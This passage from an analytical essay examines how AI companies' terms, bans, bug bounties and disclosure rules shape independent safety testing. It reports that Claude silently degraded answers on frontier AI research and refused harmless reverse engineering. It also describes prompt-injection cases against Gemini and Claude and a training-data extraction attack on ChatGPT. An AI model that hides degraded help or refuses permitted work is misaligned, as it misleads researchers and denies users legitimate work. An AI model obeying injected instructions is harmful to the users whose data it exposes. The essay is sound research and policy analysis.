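| Building other models | Prohibits using output to train substitutes for OpenAI's models | Prohibits using output to train any AI model without authorisation | Prohibits using the service to develop competing products |
| Grounds for closing an account | A breach, a legal requirement or a risk of harm | Suspicion of a breach | Can ban users "at any time, and for any reason" |

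OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing". If the phrase means any safety test that OpenAI did not request, it includes the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health, although OpenAI said in response to that study that it welcomed independent research. In the same policy, OpenAI allows customers to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as the results don't help to train a rival model. OpenAI could therefore treat a researcher's 960 medical questions to ChatGPT as a prohibited safety test even if she describes them as a permitted benchmark.

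OpenAI probably doesn't intend to ban every doctor who checks its medical advice, and in 2024 Longpre and colleagues described its enforcement as often lax. But a broad rule with lax enforcement lets the company decide case by case whom to punish, and a researcher can't know beforehand how it will react to her results. OpenAI also grants exceptions to "specific partners" after reviewing the proposed use and the safeguards, so researchers it has approved have much clearer permission than those it doesn't know.

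Anthropic's rule is easier to follow. Testers must ask before trying a jailbreak, but they need no special permission under that rule to see how Claude answers an ordinary question. Anthropic also tells users that triggering one of its automatic blocks doesn't by itself mean they have broken the policy. The rule's weakness is that Anthropic can refuse to authorise adversarial tests it would prefer not to see.

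The bans on automated queries matter most to someone testing a consumer product, because business customers who use a model through an API can send it prompts from a program. Those customers face other limits. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, for example, prohibits them from bypassing safety mitigations or extracting data except in the ways the service allows. The API can also leave out features that shape the answers ordinary users see, as the researchers who tested health chatbots found, so the version that is easiest to test on a large scale may not behave like the consumer product.

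Rules against building competing models can also restrict testers. Suppose the pharmacist has five thousand conversations, too many to read, so she trains a small program on five hundred of them to pick out dangerous doses. If the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, her program is probably allowed because nobody would use it as a substitute for OpenAI's models. If the chatbot runs on Claude, she would need Anthropic's authorisation, because Anthropic's rule covers training any AI model on Claude's output.

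OpenAI's restriction covers evaluation results that someone later uses or supplies to train a rival. That could discourage a tester from publishing all her transcripts, which other people need to check her work, because a rival could download them even if she had no wish to help it. She would have a reasonable defence, since OpenAI's wording is aimed at people who supply material for training, but she would have to make it to the company that controls her account.

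The company that built the model may also want a test that the company using it doesn't. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any medication dose Claude recommends before a patient receives it. If the health company had built its chatbot on Claude and skipped that review, the pharmacist's report could alert Anthropic to the violation. Anthropic might welcome the report even as the health company closed her account.

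A researcher who thinks a ban was unfair has few ways to fight it. If an appeal fails, OpenAI generally sends the dispute to private arbitration unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account. It limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Midjourney also requires arbitration, limits its liability to a year's payments, and gives no refund for the current subscription period. A researcher who won would probably recover a few months' subscription fees and nothing for a ruined study.

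### Limits built into the product

An operator can also leave a tester's account open but change what the product will do for her. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a new restriction on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for running the first stage of training, spreading training over many machines, and designing AI chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*.

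Fable would still answer such requests, but less well. To weaken the answers, Anthropic planned to alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran ("steering vectors"), or use a version with a small amount of extra training. When Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology applied, users saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering. Anthropic stated in its 319-page system card, which described the model and its safeguards, that the new restriction was "not visible to the user".

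Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company argued that enforcing its terms this way would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

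The 0.03% figure is an average over all users, including those who do no AI research. If AI researchers accounted for 1% of Fable's traffic and sent all the affected requests, the restriction would apply to 3% of their requests. Some researchers would never notice it, while others might run into it every day.

Hiding the restriction was worse for testers than the restriction itself. Someone measuring how well Fable could do AI research might unknowingly test a weakened version and publish a score that was too low. That error would be serious because governments and safety researchers want to know whether models can speed up the development of more powerful ones. If the restriction is visible, the tester can at least report which answers it affected.

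Researchers also doubted that Anthropic could target the restriction accurately. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argued that frontier development was extremely hard to distinguish from other AI research, including much safety research, and that Anthropic's automatic filters had a history of blocking harmless requests. The Next Web (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said Fable was degrading the firm's work on running models efficiently on graphics chips.

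Within two days, Anthropic said that it would make the hidden safeguards visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It kept the restriction itself. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals altogether.

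In October, users made a similar complaint about another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the programming tool Claude Code. They said Claude was refusing harmless reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*. The refusals may be linked to a rule against recreating specific existing games, at a time when extortionists were threatening developers with cloned versions of unfinished games. These user reports don't show how often the refusals happen.

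These two restrictions affect people who use Claude as a tool as well as people who test Claude itself. Security researchers often take software apart to look for vulnerabilities. If one model refuses to help them, they can use another, but someone who wants to measure what Claude will do has to use Claude.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which eligible users can apply to have some blocks relaxed. Verifying who users are or what they do is a sensible way to tell a vaccine researcher from someone who wants to make poison. But it also means that the operator knows a tester's identity before she starts, and could in principle treat her account differently from a customer's. A journalist checking what the public receives might reasonably prefer an ordinary account with the usual blocks.

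### Do account penalties change what people test?

An account suspension can stop much more of a researcher's work than the study that caused it. Suppose a university laboratory runs ten projects through one account, and one of them has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. The laboratory would then lose all ten, so the expected loss is one project. It could sensibly drop the risky project even if it thinks a ban is unlikely.

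Longpre and colleagues reported that many researchers cautiously waited to see what happened to the first people who tested a product, then limited themselves to similar methods. They also reported that some had an incentive to study milder attacks, or to test text rather than images, because an offensive picture attracts more attention. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish.

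Some researchers may have turned to Meta's Llama models to avoid bans, but they might have chosen Llama even if no company had ever suspended anyone. A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its inner workings and rerun an experiment on exactly the same version.

Fear of a ban clearly hadn't stopped all independent testing by 2024. OpenAI could close accounts and its terms prohibited jailbreaks, but its models were still among those that independent researchers tested most. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about twenty published attacks on AI models and related tests, several of which succeeded against OpenAI's products.

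Terms of service and account bans may still have prevented some testing. The paper drew on discussions with people who had chosen to do safety research, as its authors acknowledge, and left out those who had given up or never started, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. But the authors were also campaigning for companies to protect researchers from suspension, and people who had lost accounts had more reason to talk to them than people who had tested for years without trouble, which could make the effect look larger.

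Evidence of this kind is better for social media. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit. The count is self-reported and concerns lawsuits rather than bans, but it includes people who stopped. The evidence about AI accounts includes no such count. Bans have probably changed what some researchers study, but the evidence gives no good indication of how many dangerous flaws went unexamined as a result.

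## What do bug bounties reward, and what do they leave out?

A bug bounty permits some testing that an operator's terms of service otherwise ban. As of July 2024, the rules of OpenAI's security bounty authorised any testing that complied with them, and they took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements with the tester. A bounty offers both permission and money only for the kinds of flaw the operator has agreed to consider.

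### From report to payment

The operator first publishes the programme's scope. A researcher who finds a flaw sends a report with the steps to reproduce it. The operator's staff, or a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs the programme for them, then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, new and in scope. The operator then rates the flaw's severity, which largely determines the payment.

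The operator makes most of the decisions about what a bounty rewards. Under the May 2026 policy for its security bounty, Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. If a report leads only to a warning in the documentation, Anthropic may pay $100. It promises to acknowledge each report within three business days but sets no deadline for a decision.

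Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI took the initial severity rating from a public scale that Bugcrowd maintains. OpenAI could then change the rating and the reward as it saw fit, but it had to explain any downgrade. At Google, one panel reviews all the rewards for AI flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

The researcher chooses what to look for and whether to report it, but her work may go unpaid. If she spends 40 hours on a flaw that someone else reported the day before, she normally earns nothing. People who do this for a living therefore have good reason to avoid looking for flaws the operator might refuse to pay for, so a bounty's scope affects what they study even when other research is allowed.

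Bug bounties began with security flaws, but an operator can pay for reports of other flaws too. In the summer of 2021, Twitter held a short contest to find bias in the algorithm it had used to crop photographs in users' feeds. It gave entrants the code and scored their work partly on how much harm the flaw could do and how many people it could affect. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces.

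Twitter's contest showed that judges can rank and reward reports of bias without requiring a patch for each one. But Twitter risked little, because it had already published evidence of bias in the algorithm and had begun to phase the algorithm out. An operator would risk more by offering the same prize for bias in a product it still relied on.

### What 264 AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides the broadest evidence about scope. It examines the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products, taken from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine product categories, from chatbots to tools for training models. For each company, the researchers searched three bounty platforms, the web and a collection of security.txt files, which websites use to publish their security contacts, and then checked the company's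 own site.

Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no reporting channel that could be found, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy that offered no payment, and the remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI in their policies.

Piao and colleagues divided the companies into three groups. They called 46 proactive for making some provision for AI reports. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, had only added AI products or flaws to their existing rules. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

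The largest group, 115 companies, had policies that did not address AI flaws. A report to one of these companies may still lead to a fix. The maker of the code editor Cursor, for example, fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through its AI agent, although the company's policy did not mention AI. But a researcher can't know beforehand whether a company will treat her finding as a vulnerability.

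Piao and colleagues classed the remaining 103 companies as restrictive. Only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports, and the other 96 had no channel for them. That label is harsh for a start-up that hasn't yet set up a security address, but a researcher with something to report is in much the same position either way.

The invented health company would not appear in this sample, because Piao and colleagues excluded businesses that merely put a chatbot on their websites. Their preliminary look at companies with minor AI features suggested that such companies had not yet adopted rules for AI flaws. The pharmacist is therefore probably less likely to find somewhere to send her report than the 36% figure implies.

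The paper also counts how often companies' policies put particular AI flaws in or out of scope. Some of its percentages differ between passages, so the table gives the counts.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be closed to the user | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its confidential parts) | 9 | 1 |
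| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small and cover only the minority of companies whose policies discuss AI. Only one company puts hallucinations in scope, so one more would double the count. Still, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be an accident of counting.

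Companies that accept reports of AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for comparable flaws. Of the 33 bounty programs that published their AI rewards, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious traditional vulnerability.

The flaws that companies accept reports about don't closely match the AI failures that become public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to both model theft and adversarial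 examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, but together these made up less than 10% of the incidents.

The database relies heavily on news stories and public submissions, so the mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. Newspapers report on a chatbot that insults a customer, but a company whose model is stolen may tell nobody. The database also counts a rude answer and a death as one incident each, so its percentages don't measure harm. They do suggest that when people see an AI system behave badly, it is often in a way that few companies pay people to report.

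### Four companies' programmes

The largest AI companies have added programmes since Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies in August 2025. The table compares the main ones at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top payment | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities | $100,000 (since 2025) | The public |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | The public |
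| OpenAI, biology (April–June 2026) | A jailbreak that gets answers to five dangerous questions | $25,000 | Approved applicants |
| Anthropic, security | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Not stated in the policy | The public |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Approved applicants |
| Google, AI products | Hijacked assistants, data leaks, model theft | $30,000 | The public |
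| Microsoft, Copilot (2025) | Security flaws in its AI assistants | $30,000 | The public |

OpenAI's security bounty paid at most $20,000 in 2024, before the company raised the limit, and was still open to reports in June 2026. A report to OpenAI's safety bounty must recommend a remedy to earn its top reward, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google's base reward stops at $20,000, but multipliers can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google's rewards also depend on the product, so a leak of sensitive data can earn $15,000 in a flagship or standard product but at most $10,000 in a minor one. Microsoft has revised its AI rules more often than any other company Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to refine its severity ratings and rewards.

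The largest bounties for finding bad model behaviour concern biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions. Anthropic gives accepted testers the questions and free access to a model, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was narrower, covering one model in one product for two months, and reserved the full $25,000 for the first person to succeed.

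It makes sense to pay most for a flaw that could help someone start an epidemic, and to vet the people looking for it. But these programmes don't help a parent with a feverish child. Anthropic's security bounty excludes harmful content and hallucinations. If the health company's chatbot ran on Claude, the pharmacist could report such problems to an email address Anthropic provides, but Anthropic doesn't promise a reward for those reports.

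The top payments are also a poor guide to what researchers earn. A few days after OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March 2026, DIGIT reported that the program had paid for two flaws, at an average of $500. The security bounty had paid for 417 by then, at a recent average of $590.95. Later in 2026, a forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, reported that the safety bounty had paid six rewards in total, with a recent average of $250, the minimum.

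At $250, a researcher who spent 40 hours on a report would earn $6.25 an hour. The post suggests three possible explanations for the low numbers: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The post favours the first explanation but notes that OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, or why. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the six rewards reflect a safe product or strict triage.

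Google has published more. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), written by two Google employees, reports that Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year and paid more than $50,000 in rewards. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same rate as in Google's other bounties. That is about 23 changes at a little over $2,000 each in rewards, not counting staff time, which is cheap for a company of Google's size. Outsiders were evidently finding problems that Google had missed or not yet fixed.

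### Does the scope follow the operator's losses?

An operator that pays for a bounty will probably buy the reports it finds most useful. Since it bears only part of the harm its users suffer, it might pay for flaws that cost it money and ignore those that mostly hurt other people. Some of the evidence fits this. Companies accepted model extraction in nine of ten mentions, and Piao and colleagues think this is probably because a stolen model is a loss to its owner. Companies accepted hallucination in one of seven mentions, and the harm from a wrong answer about medicine, for example, falls mainly on the patient.

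Other evidence fits less well. Companies accepted reports of unauthorised access to data in all nine mentions and of actions beyond a user's permissions in all eight. They also accepted reports of prompt injection, which can make a customer's assistant act against his interests, in ten of 14 mentions, and of data leakage in four of six. Google's highest AI reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data. But a leak of customers' data also exposes the operator to lawsuits and regulatory action, so these examples don't distinguish its interests from its users'.

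Copyright is a better test, because operators could lose enormous sums over it. Google's (2023) published criteria for AI reports excluded findings that its products had returned copyrighted content, and directed people to a separate channel. If potential losses determined the scope, Google should have been eager to pay for such findings. Perhaps it didn't want to pay strangers to collect evidence for a plaintiff. If so, Google excluded copyright more because of the harm a report could do to it than because of the harm the flaw could do.

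A simpler explanation is that companies accept what an engineer can confirm and repair. This would explain why they tend to accept data leaks, which usually have a definite cause, but not hallucinations or copied text, which usually don't. It would also explain why, as Piao and colleagues found, companies accepted flaws more readily when their policies described a broken security rule, such as one customer reading another's data, than when they described a type of bad answer.

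OpenAI's safety bounty fits this explanation less well. It pays for ways to get around OpenAI's limits on automation and its account bans. People will keep inventing these, as they do jailbreaks, yet the programme excludes jailbreaks. Stronger account controls protect users from spammers and fraudsters, but they also protect OpenAI's revenue and make its models harder to copy.

Which flaws earn a bounty depends more on how easily they can be fixed than on who loses money from them. The operator's losses seem to matter mostly when a flaw has no final fix and the company must decide whether to pay a bounty anyway. Habit probably plays a part too, because security teams run most bounties and tend to recognise the kinds of problem they already know how to handle.

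### Are the reasons for exclusion good ones?

When companies exclude a flaw from a bounty, they usually say they can't fix it, can't reproduce it, or don't think it affects anyone except the person who typed the prompt. Each reason is sound for some reports and weak for others.

In 2024 OpenAI's rules described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Brown and Jaycox similarly wrote that a model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so removing them all might be impossible. They are probably right, but software companies pay for the bugs people find even though nobody can remove every bug from a large program. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks because a report can help it make the next one harder to find.

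Google itself rewards reports of some problems that it can't eliminate. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Under these rules, the company should often keep the feature and limit how far people can exploit it. The same approach would work for the dosing chatbot. The health company may not be able to stop the model from giving in to a persistent parent, but it could add ordinary software that blocks any paracetamol dose above the safe maximum for the child's weight.

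The lack of a complete fix is a better reason not to pay for every variation. Google pays the first person to report each flaw, but if someone rewords a jailbreak a thousand times, it can't easily tell which versions are new. A company could deal with this by paying only for reports that lead it to change something.

Reports can be hard to reproduce because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who fail to reproduce a report and can't tell whether they made a mistake, the researcher did, or the flaw appears once in a hundred attempts. OpenAI's programme requires an attack on a user's agent to work at least half the time. According to the forum post, it accepts less reliable attacks if the result is serious enough, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

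Half is a high threshold for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. An attack that worked 10% of the time would fall short, but someone who sent it to a thousand people would hijack about a hundred of their agents. The pharmacist's dangerous answer would fall even further short if it appeared in one of every five hundred conversations. Yet if parents had a million such conversations a year, they would receive that answer about 2,000 times.

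A company can check for a rare flaw by running enough tests. If the dangerous answer appears in one in 500 conversations, the health company would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,500 conversations. These would cost $30 at two cents each, and someone who can recognise a dangerous dose would have to review them. The company could reasonably ask the pharmacist for her transcripts and the total number of conversations she ran, including the harmless ones. It would be less reasonable to close the report after trying her question only three times.

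The third reason is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which Brown and Jaycox say makes its impact hard to assess. This reason is convincing when someone works hard to make a chatbot swear at him. It doesn't apply to instructions for a weapon, where the victims are outside the conversation, or to the parent, who is in her own session but never asked for a dangerous dose.

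Eight companies in Piao and colleagues' sample also excluded flaws on the grounds that they had no demonstrable impact, and seven on the grounds that the model was behaving as expected. Asana, which makes project-management software, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". By that standard, the dosing chatbot has no flaw, because nobody breaks into anything. Google's 2023 criteria excluded harmful uses of a product that were already possible with other tools. That is a sensible way to judge whether a chatbot helps a criminal, but a parent who gets a dangerous dose from a chatbot is no safer if the same bad advice is available elsewhere.

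### A report that Google declined

In September 2025 FireTail, a company that sells security tools for AI, told Google that its assistant Gemini would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden from the user in an email or calendar invitation. FireTail warned that Gemini might then, for example, give the user false details about a meeting or misuse its access to an inbox. Google declined to treat this as a security bug, saying that an attacker could exploit it only by tricking a person, which is known as social engineering.

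Google had a point, since the attack depended on a deceptive message reaching someone who used Gemini to read it. But victims of social engineering could normally have noticed that something was wrong. Warning a user to be careful won't help if she can't see the instructions.

None of the usual reasons for exclusion justified the refusal either. The attacker and the victim were different people, so the problem was not confined to the attacker's session. A defence was also feasible, since ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all resisted the same kind of attack when FireTail tested them.

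FireTail stood to gain customers from the publicity and did not show that anyone had been hurt, so the risk may have been smaller than the company suggested. Even so, users would probably have been better off if Google had accepted the report, given that its competitors had already dealt with the problem. The following month Google opened its current AI bounty, which, according to the forum post, covers calendar invitations that make a victim's assistant do things the victim didn't intend. Google might therefore accept a similar report today.

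Operators can also misclassify a report that their own rules accept. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that an attacker could get Claude to send out a user's private data. Anthropic closed the report about an hour later as a model safety issue, a category its security bounty did not cover. Within a week it acknowledged that such reports were in scope and that it had made a mistake. A leak caused by a model following the wrong instructions is both a model problem and a security problem, and the triager who must choose one label also decides whether the researcher gets paid.

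### Bounty hunters' own incentives

Bug bounties give researchers a financial reason to exaggerate the severity of what they find. The open-source project curl, a data transfer tool that vast numbers of programs use, used to pay $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to LWN, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, called the top reward a pipe dream and said it was why "every report is labeled critical". The operator has the opposite incentive, since a lower rating saves money and looks better. Neither side is neutral, but when they disagree about severity, the operator's opinion determines the payment.

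Payment also affects how researchers report what they find. A researcher who finds one mistake with five consequences would earn more by reporting it as five flaws, which is presumably why Anthropic pays once for each underlying cause. Some people threaten to publish unless the company pays, and Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold their legal protection from anyone who does this.

Despite these incentives, the system worked well for curl for years. The project found about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities through its bounty and paid out more than $100,000, according to The Stack, or somewhat over $1,100 for each. Then plausible reports became easier to write, because a language model can produce a detailed technical report in minutes about a bug that doesn't exist.

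Suppose a sender has a one-in-500 chance of winning $10,000 with a report that takes him almost no time or money to generate. Each report is worth $20 to him on average, so he should send as many as he can. If the project's volunteers take an hour to check each one, they spend about 500 hours for every flaw they reward.

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped, but not enough, and the project ended its bounty in January 2026.

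### Programmes that closed or tightened in 2026

Google, a much richer organisation, has since had the same trouble. In March 2026 it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, including some about bugs that the AI had made up (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). On 1 October it stopped accepting most reports to its open-source software bounty until 2027, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google still accepts reports of attacks on its software supply chain, and its separate AI bounty remains open.

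Other companies limited who could report, or how much. Apple restricted the number of reports a researcher could have open after unchecked AI findings filled its review queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). The limit also affected people with real findings. The security firm Bynario said the policy had delayed its attempts to report dozens of vulnerabilities, including a macOS flaw that TechSpot valued at $200,000 (TechSpot, 2026, *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*).

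GitHub, which hosts software projects, tightened its rules in May and told researchers that one well-tested finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. In July it split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). It now pays invited researchers with a record of good reports from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $30,000 or more for a critical one, and promises them faster replies (GitHub, 2026).

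Most of these reports concerned ordinary software, so we can't tell from them how many weak reports AI companies receive about their models. But these companies face the same economics, and a fake report about a model may be harder to dismiss. A triager can run a supposed exploit against a program and see that it fails, but a flaw in a chatbot may be real even if it doesn't appear on the first attempt.

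AI tools also find real vulnerabilities, so it would be a mistake to reject every report written with them. Anthropic's policy is more sensible. The company may close false or purely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI, and it returns the work of checking to researchers by requiring them to verify each vulnerability and supply a working demonstration. This requirement suits security flaws better than the pharmacist's finding, which she can demonstrate only with many conversations.

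Rewarding people with a good record makes sense for a company with a long queue of reports, but it disadvantages newcomers. The pharmacist has never reported a flaw before and may never report another, so she would wait in the public queue behind machine-written reports, even though she knows more about paracetamol than most invited researchers.

A small deposit, which the company returned for any honest report, would deter some careless reports. At $25, it would turn the $20 expected gain from a careless report into a loss of about $5. The pharmacist could easily afford it, but a student in a poorer country might not be able to, and the company would decide which reports were honest.

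## When may a tester publish, and who else must be told?

After a tester reports a flaw, the operator wants time to fix it and some control over how the public hears about it. The tester wants credit, which may mean a published paper or a reputation that brings in more work. Users want a fix, or a warning until there is one. Security researchers and software vendors developed coordinated disclosure as a compromise between these interests, and AI companies have adopted it for products that are harder to patch.

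### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that opening a malicious document in a word processor lets an attacker take over the computer. She privately sends the vendor the steps to reproduce the attack and the date she plans to publish. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to customers. On the agreed date, the vendor announces the fix and credits her, and she publishes her account. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, so other companies can check whether their products contain the same code. If the vendor has done nothing by the deadline, she publishes anyway.

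The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, cites research which found that disclosure greatly sped up vendors' patches. The length of the delay is a convention, and it varies. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the norm. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and vendors, generally allows 45. If a vendor meets Project Zero's deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that customers can install the patch.

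### Ninety days and flaws without a patch

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities applied the 90-day rule to ChatGPT. They had found that asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it produce text memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. OpenAI could block such requests, but the model would still contain the memorised text. The researchers warned that stopping one attack does not fix the underlying weakness.

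It is also harder to tell when a company has fixed a model. As Longpre and colleagues note, a model has no clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state. Suppose the health company says it has corrected the dosing advice that went wrong in one of every 500 conversations. If the pharmacist ran 15,000 new conversations and saw no dangerous dose, she could be only 95% confident that the rate was below one in 5,000. With a million such conversations a year, that could leave up to 200 dangerous answers. She and the company could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a fix.

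Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that, for reasons like these, machine learning needed its own disclosure process. Organisers tried one at the DEF CON hacking conference that year. Participants submitted statistical evidence of flaws in a model, and an independent panel settled disputes. Testers in operators' own programmes can seldom appeal to anyone except the operator.

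Ninety days can be too short for a company that has to retrain a model, but it can also be too long, because the operator of a hosted product can change it without waiting for customers to install anything. The health company might need only a week to add a filter that blocks unsafe doses.

A tester deciding when to publish should consider whether publishing would help an attacker. The pharmacist's case involves no attacker, so secrecy would not protect parents. If 2,000 parents a year receive the dangerous answer, about 500 will receive it during a 90-day wait. The pharmacist should give the company perhaps a week or two to check her findings and then warn parents, even if the company has not fixed the flaw.

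A tester with a working attack has more reason to wait, but she can still warn users without describing the method. In 2025 Project Zero began naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, while keeping the details private.

### What bounty participants may say

The main AI bounties differ greatly in what they let participants publish. The table gives the published terms of Anthropic's two programmes and OpenAI's biology programme.

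| Programme | What a participant may say | What is confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Anything about a vulnerability, once Anthropic has given written confirmation | The vulnerability's existence and details until then |
| Anthropic, model safety | That the programme exists and that she takes part | Jailbreaks, including resolved ones, the test questions, details of models and safeguards, and other participants' names |
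| OpenAI, biology | Not specified in the announcements | All prompts, answers, findings and communications |

In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic's written confirmation, so a slow reply could delay publication. The policy also refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, which may help in a dispute.

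The terms for model safety are much stricter. A participant needs Anthropic's consent to describe a jailbreak even after the company has resolved it. But Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever participants submit. It could announce that its safeguards had held up well, and a participant who disagreed couldn't publish her evidence without Anthropic's permission.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) placed all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI repeated the clause for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), announced in July, made the programme permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must still sign an agreement. The published clause has no end date and no exception for jailbreaks that OpenAI has fixed, although the agreement itself may include either.

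Critics of such terms can fairly say that the company is buying silence. A researcher must sign before she knows what she will find. If the company then rejects her report or takes months to act on it, she can't publish the details to pressure it. She could refuse to sign and test through an ordinary account, but both companies' usage policies prohibit jailbreaking without permission, so she has to sign to get permission as well as the reward.

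The companies have a good argument against publishing the jailbreak itself. Publishing a universal jailbreak for questions about biological threats could help someone make a weapon, and a slightly reworded version might work even after a fix. Reading the prompt would make few users safer.

That danger doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. A participant could withhold her method but reveal that she had defeated a model's safeguards in August and that the company took 40 days to respond. Companies could also publish how many people took part, how many jailbreaks succeeded and how many days the fixes took. Anthropic published some of this information after a public jailbreaking contest in February 2025, reporting that four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

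The terms let both companies suppress findings that users ought to hear about, but they aren't evidence that either has done so. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, since the agreement would bind the people who knew.

### Uber's payment to two hackers

In 2016 Uber used its bug bounty to conceal a data theft. Two hackers had got into the company's private code, found login keys there and used them to download personal data. According to Courthouse News, the data covered 57 million users and included 600,000 driver's licence numbers. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the hackers demanded a six-figure sum and that Uber paid them $100,000 through a bounty programme with a nominal limit of $10,000.

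In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed non-disclosure agreements that described the theft as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data. The FTC was already investigating Uber over a similar 2014 breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified in that investigation, but neither he nor anyone else at the company told the agency about the new breach. The new breach stayed secret for more than a year, until a new chief executive learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach publicly.

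In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan argued that Uber's agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access, which would have left no felony to conceal.

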